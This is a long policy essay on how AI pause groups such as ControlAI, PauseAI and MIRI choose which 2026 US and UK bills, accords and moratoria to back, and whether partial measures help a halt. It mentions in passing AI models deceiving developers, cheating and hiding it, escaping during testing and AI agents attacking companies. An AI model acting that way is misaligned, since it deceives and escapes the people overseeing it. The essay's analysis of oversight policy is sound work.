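*Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, asks people to tell their members of Congress to pass the bill. The group's main interest in AI is more likely to be data centres' energy and water use than human extinction. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the coalition letter a week before the bill was introduced, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted "a more measured approach".

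The pause groups' positions are less clear. Sanders' announcement lists no endorsing organisations, and Roll Call and The Next Web reported no endorsement by a pause group when the bill came out. Some may have endorsed it since, as it is closer to their demands than anything else before Congress. FLI at least had contact with Sanders, as its co-founder Max Tegmark was due to speak with Geoffrey Hinton at a closed briefing that Sanders organised for members of both parties in September.

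Pause groups also have a reason to hesitate over the bill. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and MIRI, in its book campaign, also sees no use in a ban in a single country. The bill only partly addresses this objection, by making an international ban official American policy and allowing export controls to support it. The Trump administration would have to negotiate that ban, but Trump had told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

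### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI proposed its own federal law in June 2026. In early 2025 it had asked the White House to preempt state laws and replace them with a "purely voluntary" framework. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead recommends binding duties based on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under this approach, which the company calls "reverse federalism", states try out rules first, and Congress then adopts them nationally and preempts state laws on the same risks.

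The blueprint keeps the main duties in the state laws, including published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the yearly audits that Illinois requires. It also says liability law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors", although OpenAI had backed a liability shield in Illinois earlier that year.

The largest addition is a compulsory test of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, would carry out the test and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore make the test meaningless by underfunding CAISI. Under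 the Sanders–Casar bill, an understaffed department would instead prolong the pause.

OpenAI would also limit incident reports to deployed models, so the escape of an unreleased model during testing might not count.

Some of the blueprint would still be useful to a group that wants a halt. Outside assessors would regularly examine how companies use their most capable models internally and how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. CAISI would use the results to advise policymakers on matters including the pace of AI development. A government would need this information to stop AI research from running out of control, but OpenAI's plan gives it no power to act on what it learns.

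By September OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", but the blueprint contains no mechanism for slowing AI development.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration relied on voluntary agreements. In early June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In August the White House described its framework for these reviews to a handful of companies but did not publish it. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, LaCasse reports.

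On 29 September, the day Semafor reported that the Senate talks had stalled, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

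The outside audits may bring some companies under review before Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks one risks its reputation and its relations with the White House rather than a fine. A voluntary agreement also cannot preempt state laws, so in this respect the accord is better for campaigners than the Senate draft would have been.

The accord's name creates a problem for pause groups. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Trump had said that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". ControlAI, FLI and Sanders campaign for a ban on superintelligence in the older, narrower sense. Voters who have picked up the president's usage could easily think these groups and Sanders want to ban chatbots.

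### Moratoria on data centres

Sanders had proposed a different kind of pause in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop the construction of AI data centres until federal safeguards are in place. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, the sponsors wanted time to write those safeguards.

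A construction moratorium would slow the growth of computing power in the United States, and inspectors could easily see large buildings going up. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, install faster chips there, or build abroad. Better algorithms would also let them do more with the same machines. The moratorium would probably slow frontier development more after a few years than at first.

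The bill's supporters have different concerns. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition from October, cites electricity bills, water supplies, tax breaks and jobs. It says that under the required safeguards, new data centres could not raise people's utility bills or harm the environment, and would receive no public subsidies. Companies might be able to meet those conditions by paying for their own power stations, without making their models any safer. A pause group that joined this campaign would gain allies who live near the sites, but those allies might be satisfied long before the group was.

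It is unclear whether any pause group has formally backed the moratorium, but the petition asks members of Congress to cosponsor both the data centre bill and the superintelligence ban. It had only 86 of the 100 signatures it was then seeking, so it is weak evidence that many people connect the two causes.

### What had become of the proposals by December 2026

By early December Congress had passed none of these bills, and California, New York and Illinois still had their frontier-AI laws.

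| Proposal | Main federal power | Effect on state frontier-AI laws | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban of 2025 | None | Overrides them in states that take the funding | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides rules on development for three years | Discussion draft, not enacted |
| Senate draft | Blocking unsafe releases | Overrides them | Talks stalled in September |
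| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory tests, no power to block | Overrides them | Company proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause and charters | None in the sponsors' summary | Introduced, not passed |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Stopping construction | Not aimed at them | Introduced, not passed |
| White House accord | None, voluntary | None | Signed, first deadlines on 31 December |

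Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. This applies to the superintelligence ban (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) and the data centre bill. Supporters of preemption have already revived it several times in different forms, so they are likely to try again.

The next Congress may be more receptive to pause groups. Before the November elections, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify. The Democrats' victory in the midterms makes the committee more likely, although Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may not want to give up their role. On 5 November, Kleinman responded to the Senate results on behalf of FLI, saying that "the pro-human movement is winning". Any bill would still need Trump's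 signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

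## How pause groups choose which measures to endorse

The Sanders–Casar bill comes close to what pause groups want, but most measures that legislators can vote on fall far short of it. None of the groups seems to have published a full set of rules for choosing among these measures. Some have told their staff or volunteers what to ask for and what to concede. For the others, the only evidence of how they choose is which campaigns they joined.

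### ControlAI's change of method

ControlAI began with short campaigns on the Bletchley Park AI safety summit of November 2023, the EU AI Act and deepfakes. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's current strategy, said in February 2026 that it started this way to get funding. The campaigns covered extinction risk among many other subjects. Once ControlAI had money for a longer campaign on superintelligence, it tried conventional advocacy, but could not tell how much it had contributed to any outcome.

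In late 2024 it switched to what it calls the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff get a lawmaker's attention, explain superintelligence and the risk of extinction, and ask for a public action. They spend little time on persuasion because Alfour thinks people seldom need much of it once they learn of a threat to everyone's life, including their own.

Alfour also said that a group should start thinking about "practical compromises" only when it knows that all politicians have heard about the danger. García Martínez is more flexible in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, advising campaigners to decide in advance which parts of a policy are essential and be ready to give up the others. For instance, someone who would accept either a carbon tax or a trading scheme should not lose a climate bill by insisting on one of them.

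ControlAI seems willing to compromise on policy, at least at first, but not on citing extinction as the reason for it. The group kept the word "extinction" in its statement for British lawmakers, although several MPs and parliamentary staff warned that nobody would sign a text containing it. But the statement only asked for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a licensing law or even a strict transparency law could satisfy. García Martínez says the group moved on to a ban as lawmakers came to understand the issue. In Canada, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

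Its later choices fit this inferred rule. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It contained no ban, but it required the government to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in July the Labour peer Luciana Berger was leading a push through ControlAI for official recognition of the threat. Recognition alone would not restrict any company, but it would put ControlAI's central argument on record.

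On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence completely. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI*, ControlAI had drafted the bill, and bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. The government said it did not support the bill, whose second reading was set for 13 November.

### How much is a signature worth?

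In February 2026 Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 had signed its statement. Policy experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and Alfour took the signatures as proof that the experts were wrong.

One critic counted only about 35 MPs among the 112 signatories. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five signatories and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had discussed topics such as deepfakes. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harm chatbots do to children and vulnerable adults, so 35 signatures might show little more than a general dislike of AI. Another reader objected that signing a vague statement is easy for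 a politician, but passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money takes real conviction.

The signatures refute the experts' prediction, at least as Alfour describes it. They are much weaker evidence for Alfour's larger claim that briefing lawmakers works better than supporting government testing or other modest steps, since nobody has measured what the same money would have achieved if spent on those steps.

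By 5 May 2026, the number of signatories had risen to 125, including 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Its two writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI and was partly founded by ControlAI staff. They conclude that ControlAI recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate of any campaign they studied. ControlAI compares less well when only MPs are counted, as this table shows.

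| Campaign | MPs | Time taken | MPs per month | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 3 | A statement on extinction risk and regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 3 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 7 | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 | A motion for a binding climate law |

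ControlAI had a harder start than the others. It had no contacts in Parliament, about three people lobbying British lawmakers, and a subject most lawmakers had never heard of. But it has not yet changed a law, whereas the Big Ask campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

ControlAI's choice of measures may partly reflect whom it meets. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between a minister and ControlAI. Backbench MPs can sign statements, but ministers largely decide which bills get enough parliamentary time to pass.

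Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 in support of Sobel's ban. This is better evidence of commitment because the signatories backed a particular bill, and those from Labour asked for something their own government did not want.

ControlAI has recently grown mostly outside Britain. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. By August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* put the number at more than 400 in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, with over 30 supporters in Canada. The British total was still "over 125".

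### PauseAI US: a treaty first, one bill as a fallback

PauseAI US states its rule openly. It leads with the demand for a pause, and if it falls short and gets strong regulation, "that's still a better world". Volunteers learned how to apply this at PauseCon, a lobbying conference that the group held in Washington in April 2026. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by a MIRI employee who attended in a personal capacity, lists what they asked congressional offices to do:

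- support a global treaty to halt frontier AI development
- speak publicly about the risk of extinction
- as a compromise, support the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

PauseAI US thought S. 2938, the federal testing bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, was good enough to spend part of a small lobbying budget on. The bill was stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee, so volunteers asked that committee's members to push for a vote. They also asked members of the foreign affairs committees to hold a hearing on extinction risk and a treaty.

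*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 conference attendees. He had been lobbying in Washington since August 2024. After speaking to his first 16 offices, he said that many had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, and that they were more open to the idea than one might expect, occasionally even to a pause. He adapted his language to his audience, for example by calling a pause "pro-safe innovation". He also spent much of his time on international cooperation, because an office that learned only how powerful AI might become could decide that America had to build it before China.

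The Center for AI Policy, another group lobbying Congress at the time, reported the opposite. When it raised a ban or a pause, congressional staff stared blankly and soon ended the meeting. Both accounts may be accurate. De Simone had asked for meetings about a pause, so offices that disliked the idea could decline, and staffers are expected to be polite to visitors. Neither group published a record of what the offices did afterwards, which would be a better test than how staff behaved in the meetings.

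PauseAI US has also campaigned on measures outside its list for PauseCon. In 2025 its supporters made about 500 calls against federal preemption. Published lists of supporters of New York's RAISE Act do not include the group, but on 17 June 2025, five days after the bill passed the legislature, PauseAI US asked New Yorkers to phone Governor Hochul and tell her to sign it. In both cases a decision was near and a phone call took a few minutes. The group may choose its smaller measures on that basis, though two cases are weak evidence. A recruitment notice, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, says only that the group wants federal and state safeguards as well as a treaty.

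### PauseAI UK and a broken promise

PauseAI UK chose a much narrower target for its open letter of August 2025. It accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments when the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, Google had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in testing its models. According to a footnote in the chapter's *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, TIME then confirmed that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to the model before release.

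The narrow target had practical advantages. An MP could sign the letter without believing that AI might kill everyone or that anyone should pause it. Journalists could check the accusation, and Google could not call the demand unreasonable, since it had made the promise itself. However, the signatures don't show how many of the 60 or so signatories would support a pause. ControlAI's statement reveals more about its signatories' views, since they have all at least accepted the word "extinction".

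PauseAI UK takes a similar approach to legislation. The *Simple summary*, a briefing for British politicians, first recommends copying the requirements for published safety plans, audits and prompt incident reports that the EU and American states already have. It then proposes what it calls easy improvements, such as keeping critical infrastructure from depending on AI and letting the AI Security Institute delay or block a model after testing it. That power would amount to a licence for release, although the briefing never uses the word and does not ask for a pause. Each step starts from a law that another government has already passed, which makes it harder for a minister to call the request extreme.

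### MIRI, FLI and Stop AI

MIRI does not appear to have an official rule for bills that fall short of a pause, but its staff have given reasons for supporting one such bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's own view, calls the bill "an exciting step" because it would create a government institution able to follow what AI companies are doing and support later controls. Barnett and Scher make the same argument for building an "Off Switch" before anyone agrees to use it.

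The MIRI employee at PauseCon had mixed feelings about the same bill. Some people there called it solid regulation, while others thought its sponsors mainly wanted to send a message. The employee supported it either way but wanted campaigners to be clear about which kind of bill they were endorsing. The distinction affects how much a group should concede to get the bill passed. A weak law can still be useful, but weakening a bill that is only meant to send a message defeats its purpose.

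FLI has backed the widest range of measures, from California's SB 53 to its own strict liability bill, and has explained its reasons case by case. It called SB 53 a landmark although the law contains almost nothing from FLI's 2023 safety standards. But it fought preemption, and in a September 2026 letter it joined a coalition in insisting that states must be able to add stricter rules. Judging by these choices, FLI will support a weak binding law as long as it leaves room for stronger ones.

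Stop AI seems never to have explained publicly how it decides whether to support bills that would meet only some of its demands. It may not back them because it believes no test could ever prove AGI safe. But it is also a small group that focuses on blocking doors, so it may not follow legislation.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, founded in June 2023 to lobby Congress, feared many of the same disasters as pause groups but did not campaign for a moratorium, which it thought would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. It told congressional offices that "every step forward is valuable", and it lists seven bills whose sponsors published its endorsement. They include protection for AI whistleblowers and a bill by Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the House's preemption draft. Another, the CREATE AI Act, would give more researchers access to the computing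 power they need to work on AI, which a pause group would be unlikely to consider progress.

The centre's executive director, Green-Lowe, argued that small endorsements matter because so few groups make them. In 2024 the centre was the only listed endorser of a bill to spend $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. Without such checks, terrorists might use AI to design a weapon and order the parts by post. Green-Lowe wrote that if nobody endorses such a bill, Congress concludes that experts consider the risk unimportant.

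The centre's own model law was far more ambitious. It would have required private audits of the most advanced AI models, let a new federal office block any model whose audit it found unsatisfactory, and made wholesalers report sales of 100 or more AI chips in a quarter. Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to pause AI development if it chose to. The centre therefore supported many of the same government powers as the pause groups, and differed from them mainly in refusing to ask the government to use those powers.

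By spring 2025 the Center for AI Policy had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted its changes to their bills, none of which passed. Despite the centre's moderate programme, its usual donors then declined to renew its funding, and Green-Lowe warned that it would close within 30 days without new money. It closed in 2025 for lack of funding, according to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. PauseAI US, which asks for much more than the centre did, has so far reported 194 meetings with lawmakers and has not secured a federal law either.

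### Deepfakes, copyright and honesty

A group that wants AI development halted can find many rules that would slow it but have justifications unrelated to extinction. Critics accused ControlAI of exploiting one such rule with its deepfake campaign, which had warned that anyone with internet access could fake a person from one photograph or a ten-second recording of their voice. After Alfour defended the group's new strategy in February 2026, one critic called the old campaign misleading and its statistics cherry-picked. The critic also guessed that ControlAI had never thought deepfakes especially harmful and had mainly wanted to slow AI down.

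Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. Deepfakes do make fraud easier, and most people find sexual images made without someone's consent abhorrent whether or not AI threatens humanity. Alfour asked how serious the critic thought ControlAI had made deepfakes look, and invited the critic to argue against regulating them. The discussion ended without a response to either request, so it does not settle whether the campaign exaggerated. It also produced no direct evidence of the alleged hidden motive. Alfour had admitted a different motive, the need to get funding started, which casts some doubt on how the group chose the subject but does not make its claims about deepfakes false.

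True claims can still mislead if a group leaves out its main reason for making them. Alfour now expects other policy groups that believe in extinction risk to make this abundantly clear, and argues that many people rightly think it dishonest not to. A campaign that discussed only fraud and pornography would not meet that standard, and Alfour presents the deepfake campaign as a kind of work that ControlAI has given up. García Martínez gives a practical reason for the same standard, which is that lawmakers compare notes and soon stop trusting a group that tells each of them something different.

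PauseAI's copyright proposal is more open about its purpose. It lists slowing AI as a goal alongside the benefits for copyright and equality, so a musician who reads it can see why PauseAI wants the ban. A group can honestly back a rule for several reasons, even if slowing AI is the most important, as long as it believes the other reasons and does not hide the main one.

Motives also affect how a group drafts a rule. A law against deepfakes could target people who make sexual images of others without consent, which would hardly affect a company training a language model. A law intended to slow AI would put broad duties on every developer whose model could produce such images. A group that asks for the broad version should be able to explain why the narrow one would not protect the victims, and if it can't, lawmakers have good reason to suspect that the victims are a pretext for slowing AI.

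### Tax law, money and volunteers

A group's legal form can determine whether it endorses a bill at all. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law. Donations to it are tax-deductible, but it may spend only a limited part of its money on lobbying. Its *Gov’t Action Kit* (September 2024) set out a plan to send books and letters about AI risk to about 600 politicians. The plan left out draft legislation, and the group promised not to "step over the line into actual lobbying". The group also admitted that its grassroots lobbying had produced mixed results and no laws.

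Many charities choose a formula that lets them spend up to 20 per cent of their first $500,000 on lobbying, and a smaller share of anything above that. A charity with a budget of $500,000 could spend $100,000, including at most $25,000 on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. Unpaid volunteers' time does not count towards these limits, so a conference like PauseCon is a cheap way to lobby.

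The rules also allow a charity to call for a halt to AI almost without limit, but require it to limit its support for a modest testing bill. A treaty generally counts as legislation under the formula only once the government has begun to negotiate it, and asking a senator to hold a hearing or speak about extinction is not lobbying for a bill. Support for the Risk Evaluation Act was therefore probably the only one of the three requests at PauseCon that clearly counted against the allowance.

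The Center for AI Policy avoided the limit by registering under section 501(c)(4), which let it lobby freely and endorse two candidates for Congress. But donors cannot deduct gifts to such groups, and foundations find them harder to fund. Donors can also influence what a group asks for. Alfour says that potential funders of ControlAI often asked why they should not support something less controversial.

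PauseAI US tells volunteers that it does not work with AI companies because groups that do become dependent on them. It is much less selective about why people support it. One speaker at PauseCon described an "avalanche of outrage" about AI, and *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* interprets the group's strategy as trying to direct that anger towards a treaty. People angry about jobs or data centres may not want to phone a senator's office about a federal testing programme.

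Volunteers also have too little time to follow dozens of bills through committee. PauseAI US asks the leaders of its local groups for five to ten hours a week. At PauseCon, Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's work in the United States, advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" because a treaty in the strict sense needs the Senate's approval. The MIRI employee thought this was good advice for a policy expert but unnecessary for a worried voter, and pointed out that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign.

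## Whether partial measures help or hinder a halt

When PauseAI US lobbies for a federal testing bill, its volunteers spend time they could have spent arguing for a treaty. That makes sense if the bill reduces the danger by itself or makes a halt more likely later. But a weak law might make a halt less likely, for instance by convincing legislators that they have already dealt with the problem.

### What a weak law could build

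In a forum discussion of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, one participant doubted that either law would do much on its own and asked how supporters expected them to help. The participant suggested that the laws might be mainly symbolic and help hold a coalition together. They might also do a little good directly, as a change to insurance rules can get gay people health care without bringing gay marriage any closer. Or they might be groundwork, like a law against murder in a place with no police or prisons, which is useless at first but still necessary.

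The writer of *What is SB 1047 for?*, an essay from before the 2024 veto, replied that such bills were groundwork. They establish that governments regulate very large training runs, and that they do so to prevent catastrophes. The essay had set out how SB 1047 could lead to something stronger:

1. Researchers develop tests that show whether a model can do dangerous things, such as deceive its developers or invent a bioweapon.
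2. A frontier model turns out to have one of these abilities, and officials ask the company how it knows that the model is safe.
3. The company produces a plan, which is probably bad, and the state's expert board tells the attorney general so.
4. Development stops until companies have plans that make sense to officials.
5. Researchers invent tests that can show a capable model is safe, and legislators make those tests compulsory.

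The fourth step is a pause. According to the essay, the original bill would have let the attorney general impose one, but the amended version left it to a further political decision. So even by this supporter's account, campaigners would have had to win a second, harder fight for a pause.

In 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and the withholding of Claude Mythos Preview partly tested the theory that partial measures help bring about a halt. California's SB 53 does not require developers to report dangerous test results, and there is no sign that a filing under a state law helped start the Senate's talks on blocking unsafe models. The European Union was better prepared because by August its AI Office could demand answers from developers.

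One reader of the essay thought the bill would help mainly after a disaster that fell short of extinction, when officials could use it to hold companies liable and impose stricter standards. The essay's writer expected legislators to act after such a disaster anyway, and so thought the bill would make more difference if no clear warning came. Another reader valued the bill for its transparency, because it would make studying the companies' safety plans somebody's job, but expected companies to write long, pleasant plans that committed them to very little. Officials would need enough expertise to recognize when a plan committed a company to little, and employees would need a way to report misleading plans.

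Weak bills also get politicians to vote on the subject for the first time. California's legislature passed SB 1047, then SB 53, then a law on independent assessors, though its members may have been sympathetic from the start rather than won over by the first vote. ControlAI's experience in Britain is more suggestive. It started with a mild statement on regulation, and more than 70 MPs and peers later supported an outright ban, though it is unclear how many of them had signed the statement.

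Salib (2025) argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* for accepting modest laws when they are available. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, was answering writers who agreed that AI could cause disasters but opposed RAISE and SB 1047 because of drafting flaws. Salib argued that if such bills fail, the likely result is a worse law or none, and that even four years is a very long time in AI. The argument also applies to a pause group holding out for a halt, provided the modest law does not hinder one.

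Salib expected other states to copy the first well-drafted law instead of writing incompatible ones. They did, but they copied SB 53, and Governor Hochul replaced New York's original RAISE Act with that weaker text. Illinois then added mandatory audits to the SB 53 framework, so copying has both weakened and strengthened state rules.

Older treaties also provide an example of each outcome. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required developed countries only to halve their production and use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but in 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Public alarm about fallout then faded, testing continued underground, and a treaty against all nuclear tests has never entered into force. The Montreal Protocol required regular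 scientific reviews, and industry was developing substitutes. AI companies have no substitute for frontier models, so the test ban is the more worrying comparison. A pause group could still ask for scheduled reviews in any bill it supports, so that legislators have to return to the subject.

Describing a bill as a first step can give opponents an argument against it. *SB 1047 is Amended*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that the bill's supporters should have to meet a high standard of proof, partly because of "the potential future steps SB 1047 could enable".

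### Soares's case against SB 1047

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks SB 1047 may have done more harm than good. He had advised friends who helped draft the bill to say plainly that AI threatened human extinction and to build the bill around that threat. They did not, and he explained why he thought this was a mistake in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (26 June 2025).

Soares argued that the bill looked "fishy" because people who believed that everyone might die would hardly respond by asking companies for annual reports. He thought politicians saw it instead as an attempt to control an ordinary young industry, and he took two statements as signs of this. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said that it would protect established technology companies from new competitors.

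In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares put the overall effect of SB 1047 somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He said the bill had implied that nobody could talk about AI killing everyone and be taken seriously, and that yearly safety reports would deal with the problem pretty well. He thought it might also have hardened Cruz, Vance, and leading Democrats such as Gavin Newsom and Nancy Pelosi against regulation.

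Soares unfairly described the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, omitting its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. His description fits SB 53 much better. But his argument does not depend entirely on the text, because few politicians read the bill closely, and their impression of it could still have shaped the debate.

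The claim that SB 1047 hardened opponents now looks weaker in Cruz's case, since by September 2026 he was negotiating over a federal power to block unsafe models. If the bill did harden his position, later events outweighed the effect. He might also have opposed state regulation without SB 1047, since he objected to slowing American companies in general.

One of the friends who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson from the veto, that the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares admitted that the veto was consistent with both views. Three months after Soares's post, Newsom signed SB 53, a much weaker bill from the same senator. That is good evidence for the friend's view of what could pass. It is less relevant to Soares's main concern, whether passing such a bill would help people understand the danger.

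Soares cited the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, as evidence that frankness works. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. The friend who had helped write SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but still wasn't sure that a franker bill would have been better in 2023. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, including some who had praised it privately. Endorsing a book is also much easier than voting to restrict an industry.

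### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagreed in the same comments. He thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of AI taking over, although it fell well short of what he wanted from regulation. He argued that a more restrictive version would have been less likely to pass, because opponents could have attacked it more easily and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked whom a stronger bill would have won over, since it surely would not have been the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against the weaker one.

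Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, openly and narrowly about extinction, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He remembered saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, and much more useful if it did pass. He acknowledged that this memory might be hindsight. Soares and Shlegeris therefore roughly agreed about the bill's chances of passing. They differed mainly over how much a failed bill can achieve by changing what politicians talk about.

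They also disagreed about why Washington had become more willing to discuss extinction. Shlegeris credited AI's growing abilities almost entirely. Soares said that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates had caused much of the change since then. He also thought that stories of AI models cheating and hiding it had persuaded people at least as much as the models' growing abilities had.

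If Shlegeris is right, a state bill has little influence on the chances of a halt either way, so a pause group can judge it by its direct effects. If Soares is right, legislators also infer something about the size of the danger from every bill, and a small bill may lead them to think the danger is small. Events in the autumn of 2026 offer some support for both views. Senators began to negotiate after AI agents had attacked real companies, which fits Shlegeris's view. But they were reportedly motivated in large part by a researcher who resigned with an open warning about extinction, as Soares might have predicted.

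Another commenter in the thread agreed that the bill should have been stronger and clearer, but thought that this was politically impossible and that no bill would therefore have been better than the one Newsom vetoed. A different commenter, who put the risk of disaster at about 25 per cent, hesitated to join a campaign to stop AI because it could make things worse in many ways. The commenter compared such a campaign to that of the Iranian leftists who said confidently that the Shah's regime should end, and who then had little say over what replaced it.

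Soares does not object to working on small measures. He wrote that advocates could tell a senator their real views and then cooperate where their interests overlap. A pause group can avoid most of his criticism by supporting a weak bill while saying publicly why it is not enough. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues did something close to this in 2024 when they called SB 1047 the bare minimum. Legislators may still vote for the bill and ignore the explanation.

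### Do calls for a pause cost moderate bills support?

Open demands for a halt could also make modest bills harder to pass. In another forum discussion, one commenter was glad that PauseAI existed but thought it was politically harmful to say "I want a Pause, but I am willing to negotiate", because opponents would quote only the first half. The commenter argued that a group that asks only for basic reporting is much harder to attack, and that the reporting is still valuable. Somebody replied that when a whole movement takes this position, it has failed to widen the range of policies that politicians will consider.

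Opponents of SB 1047 attacked the bill by pointing to its supporters' beliefs. One online appeal to block it called its co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, extremist because the center thought AI research was likely to cause human extinction. The appeal concluded that the bill was meant to harm research. The bill contained no pause, and opponents could make the same attack against anyone who said that AI might kill everyone, so keeping quiet about a pause would not have protected the bill.

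Radical groups can change how much support moderate groups in the same movement receive, which sociologists call a *radical flank effect*. The effect can be positive, if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, or negative, if they make the whole movement look unreasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, the first about animal rights and the second about climate change.

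In the climate experiment, participants read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Independently of this, some read that the group held peaceful marches, and others that its members damaged property and threw stones at oil company employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

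Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. This effect was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary. The effect in the animal rights experiment was almost the same relative size. Participants who had read about violence found the moderates less radical by comparison and identified with them more. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policy or animal rights in general.

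The demand to end fossil fuels within a year, by contrast, had no significant effect on support for the moderates. This result matters most for AI because the largest pause groups combine a radical demand with moderate tactics such as marches, phone calls and briefings. In the closest comparison, average support for the moderate group was 68.4 among participants who read about peaceful marches for a 15-year plan and 70.2 among those who read about peaceful marches for a one-year plan. With roughly 400 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, PauseAI's demand for a pause would not help or hurt a moderate bill much.

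In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand reduced support for the group that made it more than radical tactics did. Support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when the group demanded an end to all use of animals for food, and from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics. A group that demands a pause may therefore lose support without increasing support for its allies.

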